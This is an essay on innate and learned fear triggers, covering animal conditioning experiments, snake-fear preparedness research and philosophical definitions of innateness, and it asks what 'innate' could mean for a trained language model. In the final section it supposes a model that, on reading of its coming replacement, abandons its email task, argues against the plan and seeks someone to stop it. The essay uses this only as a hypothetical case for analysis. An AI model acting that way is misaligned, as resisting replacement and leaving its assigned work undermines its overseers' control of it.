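# Innate triggers in systems whose dispositions are all trained

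## What is an innate trigger?

An innate trigger is a stimulus that sets off one of an animal's survival reactions, such as freezing, fleeing or feeding, even the first time the animal meets it. A learned trigger sets off such a reaction only because of something that happened to the animal earlier. The distinction comes from neuroscience, and it is unclear what, if anything, would count as innate in an artificial neural network, which gets nearly all its dispositions from training.

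Papes, Logan and Stowers (2010), in *The vomeronasal organ mediates interspecies defensive behaviors*, tested inbred laboratory mice that had never encountered another species. The mice smelled a cat (from a neck swab), a snake (from shed skin) or a rat (from urine). They avoided the source or approached it in a low, stretched posture that researchers read as risk assessment, and their blood contained more of the stress hormone ACTH. Rabbit urine, which was also a complex natural smell and just as new to the mice, had none of these effects, so novelty alone does not explain the reaction.

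A tone, by contrast, had to be paired with a shock to make mice freeze in *Consolidation of auditory fear memories formed by weak unconditioned stimuli* (Kishioka, Uemura and colleagues, 2013). The researchers put mice in a chamber, played a tone for a minute and gave them a weak one-second foot shock as it ended. The next day, in a new chamber, the mice froze when the tone sounded. Other mice got the same shock and tone in one session, but the shock came as soon as they entered and the tone more than two minutes later. These mice hardly froze at the tone. The study used only thirteen mice, but the gap between the groups was wide, and the comparison rules out the idea that a shock simply makes a mouse freeze at any sound.

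### Survival circuits

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2012), in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, proposed the term "survival circuit" for the machinery behind both reactions. A survival circuit detects a particular kind of challenge or opportunity and organises the animal's response to it. His minimum list covers defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. He traces these functions back to single-celled organisms such as bacteria, which have no neurons but retreat from harmful chemicals and take in nutritious ones. He identifies a circuit by its function, so the movements it produces can vary. A bat escapes by flying and a whale by swimming, but on his account both use much the same defence circuit.

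Circuits have to be selective. A defence circuit, for example, must respond to predators and to hostile members of the animal's own species, but not to mates or food. Once something activates it, the animal may immediately freeze or flee. Its brain releases chemicals that raise arousal, its glands release stress hormones, and its attention narrows to whatever is relevant to the danger. Defence takes priority over eating, drinking and sex, and the animal forms new memories. The arousal also makes the circuit easier to activate, so a threat that stays in view keeps the reaction going. LeDoux calls the resulting condition of brain and body a "global organismic state". Circuits for food or mating, by contrast, mainly make the animal search when the food or mate is not yet there.

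LeDoux separates all this from conscious feeling, mostly because of research on people. *Coming to terms with fear* (LeDoux, 2014) reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which conscious memory depends on, can acquire a bodily reaction to a warning signal without remembering the training. Patients with damage to the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in the brain, remember the training but do not acquire the reaction. Threatening images that appear too briefly for anyone to notice still produce bodily responses, and people who are told to look inward for a feeling report none. One woman who had lost the use of her amygdala on both sides could still feel afraid. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) attributes these findings to two routes along which the senses send information about a threat. One leads to the amygdala, which controls behaviour and bodily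 changes, and the other to circuits in the cortex, which assemble the experience of fear.

The 2023 review *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* places LeDoux in a group of theorists who think that no such circuit is enough by itself to produce a felt emotion. But Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear* describes a vigorous debate that his proposal reignited, and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp took similar behaviour in animals and people as strong evidence of similar feeling. The human findings show that defensive responses can occur without any feeling that people can report, which leaves open whether a rat feels anything. The debate has little bearing on the idea of a trigger, which is whatever activates the circuit, whether or not a feeling follows.

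### Two ways to recognise a threat

According to LeDoux, innate programming or past experience determines which stimuli trigger a survival circuit. He describes innate programming as "genetically specified synaptic arrangements that are established in early development" (synapses are the connections between nerve cells). Natural selection has shaped these arrangements, so members of a species respond to certain stimuli in much the same way.

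A table in the same paper defines innate and learned triggers. An innate trigger produces innate responses "without the need for prior exposure to the stimulus" and mobilises the rest of the brain to deal with the challenge or opportunity facing the animal. A learned trigger can produce the same innate responses "after being associated (via Pavlovian conditioning) with an innate trigger", and it mobilises the brain for whatever it signals. On this wording, a learned trigger presupposes an innate one.

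Innate programming concerns where the wiring came from, while the table entry concerns what the animal did not need to experience. Both apply to a mouse that avoids cat smell, but the second can apply without the first. Suppose a mouse has learned to freeze at one tone and then freezes at a slightly higher one that it has never heard. This response comes from learning, not genetic programming, but the table entry alone, with "the stimulus" read very narrowly, would wrongly classify the higher tone as an innate trigger.

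LeDoux allows that experience can change the timing and strength of an innate response, and that conditions during development and later life affect how an animal processes innate stimuli. The response itself counts as innate whether its trigger is innate or learned. For example, a mouse can learn to freeze when it hears a tone, but it does not have to learn how to freeze.

LeDoux's examples for rodents include predator odours, the high-pitched alarm calls of their own species, very loud noises and bright open spaces. For primates, he lists fearful and aggressive faces and the sight of snakes and spiders, though researchers disagree over whether the reaction to snakes is inborn or only very easy to learn.

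Many of these triggers are simpler than the things they stand for. Niko Tinbergen, Konrad Lorenz and other early ethologists, who studied instinctive behaviour, thought largely in terms of whole patterns that an animal recognises. Researchers now put more weight on single features. A rat can react to certain chemicals in a cat's odour without perceiving a cat, and people can recognise some emotional expressions from the eyes alone.

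Papes and colleagues looked for the molecule in rat urine that makes mice defensive. They tested fractions of the urine on mice that had never smelled a rat, and narrowed the activity down to one prominent protein. When they had bacteria make that protein, so that nothing else from a rat could be present, it still triggered the defensive behaviour. So did Fel d 4, a related protein from cat saliva. Mice excrete proteins of the same family in their own urine, but these provoked no defence when presented on gauze. The team also tested mice with a genetic defect that silences the vomeronasal organ, a sensor in the nose separate from the ordinary sense of smell. These mice walked up to a live, anaesthetised rat and investigated it, undeterred by whatever else they could sense of it.

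Such molecules appeal to experimenters because they engage fewer receptors than a natural odour, which makes the circuit easier to trace, as the review *The smell of fear* points out. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that one molecule accounts for the whole reaction to a cat. Nguyen, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothalamic representation of the imminence of predator threat*, gave mice swabs of cat saliva. With fresh saliva the mice froze for more than half of a ten-minute test, and with saliva four hours old for less than a fifth of it. Fel d 4 on its own caused no freezing, and old saliva held about as much of it as fresh. So that protein may be enough for wary avoidance, while freezing depends on something else in the saliva, perhaps a mixture, that nobody has yet identified. (The cats lived in the same animal facility as the mice, which makes this a weaker test of a response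 without prior exposure than the 2010 experiment.)

### How a tone becomes a trigger

Pavlovian conditioning, named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, is the process by which a neutral stimulus comes to elicit responses as a significant one does. Psychologists call the significant stimulus, such as a shock, the unconditioned stimulus, and the neutral one, such as a tone, the conditioned stimulus. Experimenters use shock because it mimics the tissue damage of a predator's bite, which mice find aversive without having to learn to.

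According to LeDoux, signals from both stimuli reach the lateral amygdala, the part of the amygdala that receives input from the senses. Before training, the tone excites cells there only weakly, while the shock excites them strongly. When the two coincide, the shock's strong excitation of these cells strengthens the connections that carry the tone signal. The cells then switch on genes and build new proteins, which make this temporary change last. After that, the tone alone excites the lateral amygdala enough to send a signal through the amygdala's output region to a part of the brainstem that controls freezing.

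Building proteins takes time, and Kishioka and colleagues interrupted it by injecting a drug that blocks protein production into the striatum, a region that helps store the memory when the shock is weak. Mice given the drug immediately or an hour after training froze less the next day. The drug made no difference when given three hours after training. With a stronger shock, it made no difference even when given immediately.

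A shock makes a rat jump and run, whereas a tone that predicts a shock makes it freeze. LeDoux therefore rejects the idea that the tone takes over the reflex to the shock. Training changes the significance of the tone, which becomes a threat, and the circuit responds in a way that suits a harm still to come.

This kind of learning may need only one pairing, and the two stimuli do not have to overlap, according to the 2023 review *Update on neurobiological mechanisms of fear*. The result often lasts for life. Some pairings work better than others. Animals associate a taste with nausea more readily than with shock, which was an early hint that they are more prepared to learn some associations than others.

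A learned trigger also does more than release a reflex. In experiments that LeDoux reviews, a tone previously paired with shock makes a hungry rat press less on a bar that delivers food, and a tone previously paired with food can make a full rat eat. A hungry rat will even learn to press a bar just to hear the food tone, so the tone has become a reward that can drive further learning.

### How a language model is made

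Artificial neural networks have no genes, and the people who build them use their own vocabulary. A company building a chat assistant might want it to have a disposition to refuse when a user asks how to make a nerve agent.

The engineers start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. A large model has many billions of weights, which play roughly the role of synapse strengths in a brain. The architecture is the number of units and layers and the way the units are connected. The engineers choose it before training, and it stays fixed while the weights change.

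Before training, the network's weights are mostly random numbers. The network takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. With random weights, these probabilities are nearly equal, so the output is gibberish whether the question is about nerve agents or soup.

Pretraining comes next and is the longest stage. Engineers run an enormous body of text through the network, which predicts each next word. Suppose the text reads "she opened the door", and after the first three words the network gave "door" a probability of 2 per cent. The training procedure works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would have raised that probability, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of words. By the end, the network predicts text well and has learned grammar, many facts and a good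 deal about how people behave, including that they refuse some requests. It has no settled role yet, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Engineers usually begin by training the network to continue text in the manner of sample conversations, some of which show refusals of requests like the one about nerve agents. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model writes answers and a reward function gives each one a numerical score. The reward function may check whether a computer program passes its tests, or it may be a second network that has learned to imitate human judgements. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Refusing the nerve-agent request scores much higher than supplying a recipe, so after enough rounds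 the model usually refuses. The reward function remains separate from the network being trained, and users never interact with it. After the company releases the assistant, the weights normally stay fixed.

AI researchers often use "trigger" to mean a phrase that an attacker plants in the training data to set off hidden behaviour later, but LeDoux's sense involves no sabotage. Suppose some part of the assistant worked like a survival circuit, detecting a kind of danger and organising the response to it. It might respond to a dangerous request in wording that no one had used before, much as a mouse responds to its first cat. But before training, when its weights were random, it would have responded to nothing in particular. If every disposition of a system comes from training, which of its triggers, if any, could be innate?

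## Is fear of snakes innate, or only easy to learn?

An animal may not react to a stimulus at first, yet learn to fear it with far less experience than it needs to fear other things. Psychologists call this preparedness. Fear of snakes is the standard example, but the idea grew out of experiments on rats.

### Rats, sickness and shock

In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia was studying what low doses of radiation do to rats. The radiation seemed to have little effect, except that the rats drank less. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) reports that this happened only in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, and never in the home cages, which had glass ones. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste. When he flavoured the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats drank much less of it.

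In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise with every lick. They then made some rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a foot shock. After several rounds they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had fallen ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

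The reversal must depend on how well a particular signal goes with a particular consequence. If rats noticed tastes more than lights, both groups would have avoided the taste more, and if illness were a harsher punishment than shock, the sick rats would have avoided everything more. Learning theorists at the time mostly assumed that the same laws held for any signal and any consequence. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals turned the paper down, with some reviewers objecting that it had too many treatments and others that it had too few. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid a size, and illness made them avoid a taste.

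The 1966 experiment had no control groups, which was a real weakness. A rat that has just had a shock may be jumpy about any light or noise, even if neither came before the shock, and a sick rat may be wary of any new taste. Domjan and his student Van Miller showed in 1981 that both effects exist but are short-lived. The jumpiness was gone five minutes after the shock, and the wariness was gone six hours after the injection.

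Miller and Domjan gave every trained rat both a shock and a bout of illness, a day apart, and presented a signal, either a light or the taste of saccharin, before only one of them. Each rat had a single pairing and was tested several days later. Rats that had seen the light before the shock, or tasted saccharin before the illness, almost stopped drinking when the signal returned. Pairing light with illness or taste with shock had no detectable effect. Because all these rats had experienced both shock and illness, general wariness cannot explain the difference.

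The rats may have learned the rule earlier in life, since an adult rat has eaten many meals and its gut sensations follow tastes more reliably than they follow lights. To test this, Domjan and another colleague, Gemberling, used one-day-old rats. Pups of that age cannot yet see or hear, so the feel of a cardboard surface replaced the light. Illness turned the pups against saccharin but not against cardboard, and shock did the opposite. A critic could still appeal to experience in the womb, but Domjan finds a strong genetic basis more plausible. He also points out that fewer than a dozen published studies have used the full design with both signals and both consequences, even though the result is a staple of introductory textbooks.

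### Seligman's continuum

In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman drew a general conclusion from findings like these. As he later described it, evolution has prepared organisms to associate certain events, left them unprepared to associate others, and made them "contraprepared" for others still (Seligman, 1980). Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* describes this as a continuum based on how much training an animal needs to learn an association. An animal may learn a prepared association in a single trial, but an unprepared one only after repeated pairings. Contraprepared associations are very hard to learn, and the animal may never learn them. For a rat, the link between a taste and illness is at the prepared end, and the link between a light and illness is near the other.

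Preparedness is a matter of degree, and the continuum can be extended to innate triggers, which need no training. A counterpart in machine learning is "inductive bias", which means whatever apart from the data makes a learner favour some conclusions over others. Seligman complained in 1980 that people cited his paper mainly as lip service to evolution, and that it had not changed how they did research.

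In 1971 Seligman applied the idea to phobias. As Cook and Mineka (1989) explain in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, he was trying to account for why many people have a phobia of snakes, spiders or heights but few have one of hammers, electrical outlets or guns, although modern people are at least as likely to have a bad experience with the latter. He proposed that ancestors who quickly learned to fear the dangers of their time left more descendants, and that we have inherited their readiness to learn such fears.

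Öhman and Mineka (2003), in *The Malicious Serpent*, trace the origin much further back, to early mammals living among large reptiles. They cite a survey of New Englanders in which 38 per cent of women and 12 per cent of men reported an intense fear of snakes, more than for anything else on the list. They also cite a review of field observations in which primates of eleven genera responded to nearly every encounter with a large snake by giving alarm calls, keeping away or mobbing it. These findings are consistent with either an inborn fear or one that nearly everybody learns.

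### Monkeys that learned from videotape

Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, but most of those raised in a laboratory are not. Susan Mineka and her colleagues had found that a laboratory monkey can quickly acquire the fear by watching a wild-reared one panic. Cook and Mineka wanted to know whether monkeys can learn to fear any object this way or only some. Laboratory monkeys are suitable for testing this because they have never encountered a snake, whereas human adults have heard about snakes since childhood.

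Cook and Mineka needed a monkey to act as afraid of flowers as of a snake, because how frightened an observer becomes depends heavily on how frightened the other monkey looks. They filmed two monkeys, one from the wild and one that had learned its fear in an earlier experiment, reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake. They then edited the videotape to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers, so the monkey on the screen behaved identically in both versions. The tapes also showed it reaching calmly over wooden blocks.

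The first experiment used twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys. Each sat in a cage facing an open transparent box and had to reach over whatever was in it to get a treat from a ledge behind the box. The researchers timed each reach, up to one minute, and counted signs of disturbance from a list of twelve, such as grimacing, clutching the cage or retreating to the back of it. Before any training, the monkeys reached over the toy snakes or the flowers about as quickly as over the blocks, and showed little sign of distress.

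Over the next three to four weeks, each monkey had twelve sessions and watched two tapes of about eight minutes each per session. One group saw the snake version and the other the flower version. Afterwards the snake group took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block, and showed more disturbance. The flower group reached over the flowers as before. The flowers were more conspicuous to a human eye and the toy snakes did not move, so neither conspicuousness nor movement explains the difference.

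The study has some limitations. The television screen blocked the experimenters' view, so they could not systematically record how the monkeys reacted to the tapes. The final test came only two to five days after the last session, although earlier experiments had shown that snake fear lasts at least three months. Cook and Mineka also tested the monkeys in a different apparatus, where some results fell just short of statistical significance, but they left the details out of the paper.

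Their second experiment, with twenty other monkeys, replaced the snake with a toy crocodile and the flowers with a toy rabbit, which is a fairer comparison because a rabbit is also an animal. This time every monkey saw both toys on tape. For one group, the monkey on the screen panicked at the crocodile and was calm with the rabbit, and for the other group it did the reverse. Only the group that saw panic at the crocodile came to fear it. The others feared neither toy, and were if anything slightly less disturbed by the rabbit than before. If seeing a panicking monkey merely made observers edgy about anything that looked like a reptile, both groups should have come to fear the crocodile.

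The increase in disturbance behaviour at the crocodile just missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = .0126 against a limit of .0125), but this hardly matters given the clear delay in reaching. When they tested the monkeys after four, eight and twelve sessions, the fear had already levelled off by the fourth session.

A companion experiment tested whether monkeys are just bad at learning about flowers. Cook and Mineka used the videotaped snakes and flowers as signals for a food reward, and the monkeys learned at about the same rate with either. As with Garcia's rats, the learning advantage is specific to a particular pairing, here snakes with fear.

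Cook and Mineka concluded that the difference very probably evolved, since these monkeys had no earlier experience of any of the four objects. They were more cautious about why it evolved. India, where rhesus monkeys evolved, has many venomous snakes, but there was little direct evidence that snakes had preyed on monkeys, and even less for crocodiles. Their wild-reared monkeys did fear small lizards and the toy crocodile, but they may have generalized their fear of snakes to things of a similar shape. Cook and Mineka suggested studying primates from places without dangerous snakes, since those primates should lack the bias if predation produced it.

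The results also don't show how a monkey recognises a snake it has never seen. It might carry something like a stored image of one. Another proposal is that it responds to features that frightening animals share, such as sliminess or sudden movement, but a motionless rubber toy snake has neither and can still frighten monkeys. This counts against those particular features but doesn't show that there is a stored image.

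### Is a snake an innate trigger?

LeDoux lists snakes among the innate triggers for primates and writes that they have an "innate propensity" to trigger defence. He also mentions that some threat processing in primates involves rapid learning about "prepared" stimuli. But the laboratory monkeys reached over toy snakes without hesitation until they had seen another monkey panic, so by the definition in his table, the snake was not an innate trigger for them.

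It fits his definition of a learned trigger quite well. The panicking monkey would be the innate trigger, since his list for primates also includes fearful faces. Cook and Mineka likewise treat the panicking monkey as the unconditioned stimulus, because seeing it disturbed the observer monkeys.

That classification is correct but incomplete. It puts the snake in the same class as the tone that a mouse learns to fear after a shock, and leaves out the fact that flowers could not take the snake's place. LeDoux's idea of innate programming covers this difference, which the table omits. The monkeys plausibly inherited some wiring that concerns snakes, but they showed no fear on first sight and needed exposure to become afraid. So only one of his two descriptions of innateness seems to fit the monkeys, and the other fits the mouse's response to the slightly higher tone.

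Mice and rats with no experience of foxes freeze at a single compound from fox droppings, according to *The smell of fear*, so the reaction itself is unlearned. In laboratory monkeys, only a readiness to connect snakes with danger is unlearned. A monkey that grows up without seeing either a snake attack or a frightened companion may never develop the fear. Anyone who sorts triggers into innate and learned has to decide whether an inherited readiness is enough to make a trigger innate, and LeDoux gives one answer in his list and another in his table.

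The monkeys' fear of snakes is learned under the stricter wording in the table, with a bias that is probably inherited. Snakes could stay on the list as innate triggers for wild monkeys, since practically all of them become afraid, but "innate" would then mean something like "reliably present in the normal environment". The stricter wording is more useful because the looser one would also cover a great deal of ordinary learning.

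### Are people prepared to fear snakes?

Experimenters cannot raise children without knowledge of snakes or give adults a phobia, so the evidence from people is more indirect. The usual experiment, which Arne Öhman and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, pairs pictures with a mild electric shock. Some participants see snakes or spiders before the shock, and others see flowers or mushrooms. The researchers measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises as the palms sweat and indicates arousal. Then they keep showing the pictures without the shock and measure how long the response takes to fade, a process called extinction.

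Öhman and Mineka report that responses to snakes and spiders were stronger and lasted longer than responses to flowers and mushrooms, and that this difference disappeared when what followed the picture was not unpleasant. Snakes also sped up the heart, as fear does, while flowers slowed it, as paying attention does. In further experiments, a picture appeared for only 30 milliseconds before a scrambled image replaced it, too briefly for people to recognise. People who had learned to expect a shock after snakes still responded to the hidden snakes, but people who had learned to expect one after flowers did not respond to hidden flowers.

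Öhman and Mineka infer from all this that mammals have a "fear module", a brain system centred on the amygdala that responds automatically to the recurrent threats of the evolutionary past and is largely independent of conscious thought. They think reptiles shaped its original design and later evolution added other stimuli, such as angry faces in social primates. They do not claim that humans have a module just for snakes. Conditioning can give almost any stimulus access to the module, but the old threats gain access more easily.

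In 2018, Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 skin-response studies of whether responses to snakes and spiders resist extinction better than responses to neutral pictures. Only 10 of the 27 tests were statistically significant. They concluded that the effect replicates poorly, and suspected that journals had published the early successes selectively.

However, Del Giudice argues in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that counting successes can mislead, because most small studies will miss an effect that is real but small. He rechecked the original papers and found that one had never run the critical test. He thought another should count as a success, which made 11 successes in 26 studies.

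He then looked at how the significant p-values, those below .05, were distributed. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Without a real effect, the significant p-values should be spread evenly between zero and .05. A real effect should make them cluster near zero, as these did, so selective publication alone cannot explain the results.

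Del Giudice estimated the size of the effect as an adjusted partial eta squared of .035, which means it explains roughly 3.5 per cent of the variation in people's responses that remains after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. Without the studies by Öhman's own group, the estimate fell to .012. He warns that both figures are rough, because many papers did not report the numbers he needed and he had to fill the gaps with averages.

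To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of .012, a typical study would need between 100 and 230 participants, depending on how closely each person's responses to the different pictures correlate. The median study had 54, which gives a chance of between 27 and 54 per cent, in line with the share of studies that did find the effect. Del Giudice therefore thinks the theory is worth keeping for now, but that preparedness may be too weak to explain why people develop phobias. He calls for large studies with the analysis fixed in advance. The hidden-picture results also deserve some caution, because they come from the group whose extinction effects were the largest.

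The experiments with monkeys and people also measure different things. Cook and Mineka saw a difference in whether monkeys acquired any fear. People learn about flowers and snakes at much the same speed, and any difference is in how slowly the response fades. Cook and Mineka suspected that the human procedure is so easy that everybody learns almost at once, which would hide any advantage in learning. A mild laboratory shock may also be too weak to activate whatever makes a monkey terrified. Neither suggestion makes the human data strong evidence, and the case for preparedness rests mostly on the animals.

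### Other ways to explain the bias

Even a reliable effect in humans would not need an evolutionary explanation. Davey (1995), in *Preparedness and phobias*, argues that people come to the laboratory already expecting bad things to follow snakes. This expectation depends on how dangerous they think snakes are, how well a snake seems to match the unpleasant outcome, and how much they already fear snakes. Culture and personal experience affect all three. Someone with such an expectation will learn the link easily and give it up slowly. Davey allows that inherited predispositions may also exist, but he thinks the expectation explains findings that they cannot.

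Öhman and Mineka have a partial answer. In one set of experiments, people saw a random series of pictures, some followed by shock, and then estimated how often each kind of picture had come with a shock. They overestimated this for snakes but not for damaged electrical equipment, although they judged that shocks went better with the equipment. In another experiment, people expected shocks after both kinds of picture at the start, but after a random series they kept the mistaken belief only for snakes. So people seem to correct an expectation that makes sense in modern life more easily than one about snakes. But these participants had grown up with stories about snakes, which might also make the belief harder to correct.

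Guns are dangerous and everyone knows it, but they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to fear them. One experiment that Öhman and Mineka cite paired pictures of snakes and guns with a loud noise. The noise ought to suit a gun better, yet people conditioned more strongly to the snakes. The evidence from attention is weaker. Öhman and his colleagues found that people pick out a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes, and took this as a sign of an evolved detector. But *Snakes, Spiders, Guns, and Syringes* (Blanchette, 2006) found that people spot guns and syringes at least as efficiently as snakes and spiders. Fast detection can therefore come from learning, so it is poor evidence for an inherited bias.

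A more radical alternative, proposed by Stussi, Pourtois and Sander in *Enhanced Pavlovian Aversive Conditioning to Positive Emotional Stimuli*, is that people form lasting associations with anything that bears strongly on their concerns, good or bad, and not only with threats. If so, a learned response to a baby's face should last as well as one to an angry face. In two experiments, with 40 and then 60 people, they paired angry, baby and neutral faces with a mild electric stimulation. Responses to angry and baby faces both resisted extinction better than responses to neutral faces, and did not differ detectably from each other. In a third experiment, 40 men saw snakes, erotic pictures and coloured squares, and responses to the snakes and erotic pictures both outlasted responses to the squares. People learned no faster about one category than another in any of the three experiments.

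This fits poorly with a fear module that favours only old threats, but it is not yet settled. Earlier experiments did not find the extra persistence with erotic pictures, perhaps because, unlike Stussi and colleagues, the researchers did not choose pictures to suit each participant. Stussi and colleagues also cannot fully rule out that arousal amplified responses people already had to such pictures, the same kind of problem that Miller and Domjan had to deal with in rats.

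Relevance explains the monkeys' behavior less convincingly. They had no prior experience of snakes or flowers, so if snakes mattered more to them, that relevance would itself have to be inherited. And if relevance speeds up every kind of learning, they should have learned to associate food with snakes faster than with flowers, but they did not. Culture is no more convincing, because the monkeys had learned nothing about snakes except what the experimenters showed them.

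Babies are the nearest human equivalent of those monkeys. In *The Narrow Fellow in the Grass*, Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue (2009) showed films of snakes and other animals to infants of nine and ten months, who reacted no differently to the snakes. In another experiment, infants between seven and eighteen months heard either a frightened or a happy voice as they watched. They looked longer at the snakes when the voice was frightened, but not at the other animals. Looking longer is not the same as being afraid, and the older infants may have seen snakes in picture books. Still, the pattern resembles that of the laboratory monkeys, which were calm at first and then quick to connect a snake with someone else's fear. The effect disappeared when the babies saw still photographs, whereas the monkeys learned from a rubber snake that never moved.

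## What could "innate" mean for a system that is trained?

The experiments on monkeys and babies distinguish a reaction that needs no experience from a readiness to acquire one, and people call both innate. Philosophers and biologists have proposed many more meanings, and three cases help to compare them. The first is a mouse that avoids the smell of a cat the first time it encounters one. The second is a mouse that freezes at a tone because a shock once followed the tone. The third is a language model. Suppose it is sorting a company's email and reads that the company will soon replace it with a newer model. Like an alarmed person, it stops sorting, argues against the plan and looks for somebody who could prevent it. "Alarm" here means only this change in the model's output, whether or not the model feels anything.

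A model that reacts to a message about its own replacement may never have processed such a message before. The reaction still came from its training, since nobody wrote a rule that produces it.

### Genes, learning and development

The most familiar idea is that a trait is innate if the genes specify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), most philosophers reject it. Elliott Sober objects that every trait needs both genes and an environment, and that nobody can divide the result between them. If someone is six feet tall, it makes no sense to ask how many of those feet came from her genes. Saying that the genes contain the information for the trait doesn't help, because, as Peter Godfrey-Smith points out, genes code at most for the order of the amino acids in a protein. Everything further along is a consequence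 of those proteins, but the genes don't code for it, just as President Nixon's order to cover up the Watergate burglary led to the move to impeach him but was not an order to impeach him.

There are also counterexamples to equating "innate" with "genetic". In the blog post *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini notes that genetic engineers can insert a gene into a living organism, which then has a genetic trait that it acquired. He does not count mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, as genetic, but they are there from the beginning. A language model has no genes, so on this account it cannot have innate triggers, however it behaves.

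Richard Samuels defines innateness in terms of psychology rather than genes. On his view, a mental trait is innate if psychology cannot explain, even in principle, how the individual came to have it. Conditioning, perception and inference are psychological processes, so the conditioned fear of the tone is acquired. Biologists may be able to explain why a mouse avoids cats, but psychologists have to take the reaction as given.

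The best-known counterexample is Jerry Fodor's imaginary pill that gives whoever swallows it a command of Latin. No psychological process explains the ability, yet hardly anyone would call it innate. There are real cases too, such as the sociopathic traits that damage to part of the frontal lobe can cause. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must arise in normal development. The philosopher Matteo Mameli and the biologist Patrick Bateson object that nobody has explained what "normal" means here. In *Innateness and the sciences* (2006), they also doubt that the boundary of psychology is sharp enough for the definition to rely on. Some songbirds learn their song from their own species, while others produce the right song after hearing any song at all. Fodor would say that the second process is not psychological, and many behavioural biologists would disagree. Mameli and Bateson think the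 choice is unimportant.

Each step in training a language model is an arithmetical adjustment to billions of weights. If that resembles the growth of nerve cells, psychology explains none of the model's dispositions and all of them are innate, including its knowledge of French history. If it is learning, none of them are. In *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, Ritchie defends the plain view that "innate" means "not learned". He argues that using this definition does not require a complete theory of learning, only some minimum conditions that any learning process must meet. He proposes that learning must take in inputs caused by the environment and must be governed by rules. Pretraining easily meets both conditions, since the text comes from outside the network and a fixed procedure adjusts the weights. It could still fail some further condition,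 but it is reasonable to presume that a model learns its alarm.

In *Innateness and Canalization*, André Ariew argues that innateness is best defined as canalization, a notion from developmental biology. C. H. Waddington pictured a developing trait as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. In a deep valley the ball ends up in the same place even if something shakes the landscape on the way, and Waddington called such development canalized. On this definition, innateness comes in degrees. A bird that sings its species' song after growing up in silence has a more innate song than a bird that needs a tutor.

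The difficulty is that development can resist one influence and yield to another. Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery give the example of the male brown-headed cowbird, whose song depends less on hearing other males than the song sparrow's does, but much more on the responses of females than most sparrows' songs do. Which bird has the more innate song depends on whether one considers the influence of males or of females. In Mameli and Bateson's human example, a child's limbs develop normally no matter how much television the mother watches during pregnancy, but not if she takes thalidomide. So a trait can only be canalized with respect to particular influences.

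Stephen Stich had earlier proposed that an innate trait is one that appears in the normal course of development, but he noticed a problem himself. Everybody comes to believe that water quenches thirst, yet everybody learns it. Ariew replies that universality is only evidence of innateness, which depends on the developmental process behind the trait. Stich's example also fits the model's alarm. Any very large collection of text describes many people who dread dismissal, exile or death, so networks trained on quite different collections might all react with alarm to a message about their replacement. The alarm would then be canalized with respect to the choice of collection, even though every network had learned it.

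Ron Mallon and Jonathan Weinberg, in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, deal with such cases by adding a condition. A trait has to be the same across normal environments, and the process that produces it also has to be closed, meaning that it could have produced only one or a few outcomes. Training is a very open process, because the same untrained network will learn Finnish, chess notation or computer code, depending on the data engineers give it.

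### Adaptation and inherited information

Konrad Lorenz at first sorted whole behaviours into innate and acquired. He changed his approach after the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman showed in 1953 how much the environment contributes to behaviours that look fixed, and by 1965 he was asking where an animal's fit with its surroundings comes from. A woman who works with her hands develops calluses where the skin rubs, so the rubbing supplies the information about where she needs them. Ostriches are born with calluses where their legs will later take pressure. Lorenz's answer was that natural selection had supplied this information in advance and stored it in the genome. A trait is innate to the extent that inherited information of this kind explains its fit.

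One of his examples is close to LeDoux's idea of an innate trigger. Male sticklebacks, small fish with red bellies, are said to attack anything with a red underside, even if they have never met a rival. But Mameli and Bateson point out that Niko Tinbergen's famous experiment behind this claim did not replicate.

A simpler version of Lorenz's view equates innate traits with adaptations, which are traits that spread because natural selection favoured them. Ospreys are a good counterexample, since they need long practice before they can catch fish. Suppose that a mutation once made some ospreys able or eager to learn this, and that they left more offspring than the others. Catching fish would then be an adaptation, and so innate on this view, even though every osprey would still have to learn it. Lorenz's own version handles this case better, since he could attribute the readiness to learn to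 the genome and the finished skill to practice.

Information still needs explaining, and Nicholas Shea is one of the philosophers who have tried. In a weak sense, smoke carries information about fire because one predicts the other. In a stronger sense, a piece of DNA carries information about a trait if natural selection preserved it because it produces that trait. For example, one region of the human Y chromosome is an adaptation for making a body male. On this approach, a trait is innate to the degree that its development relies on inherited information that comes from natural selection.

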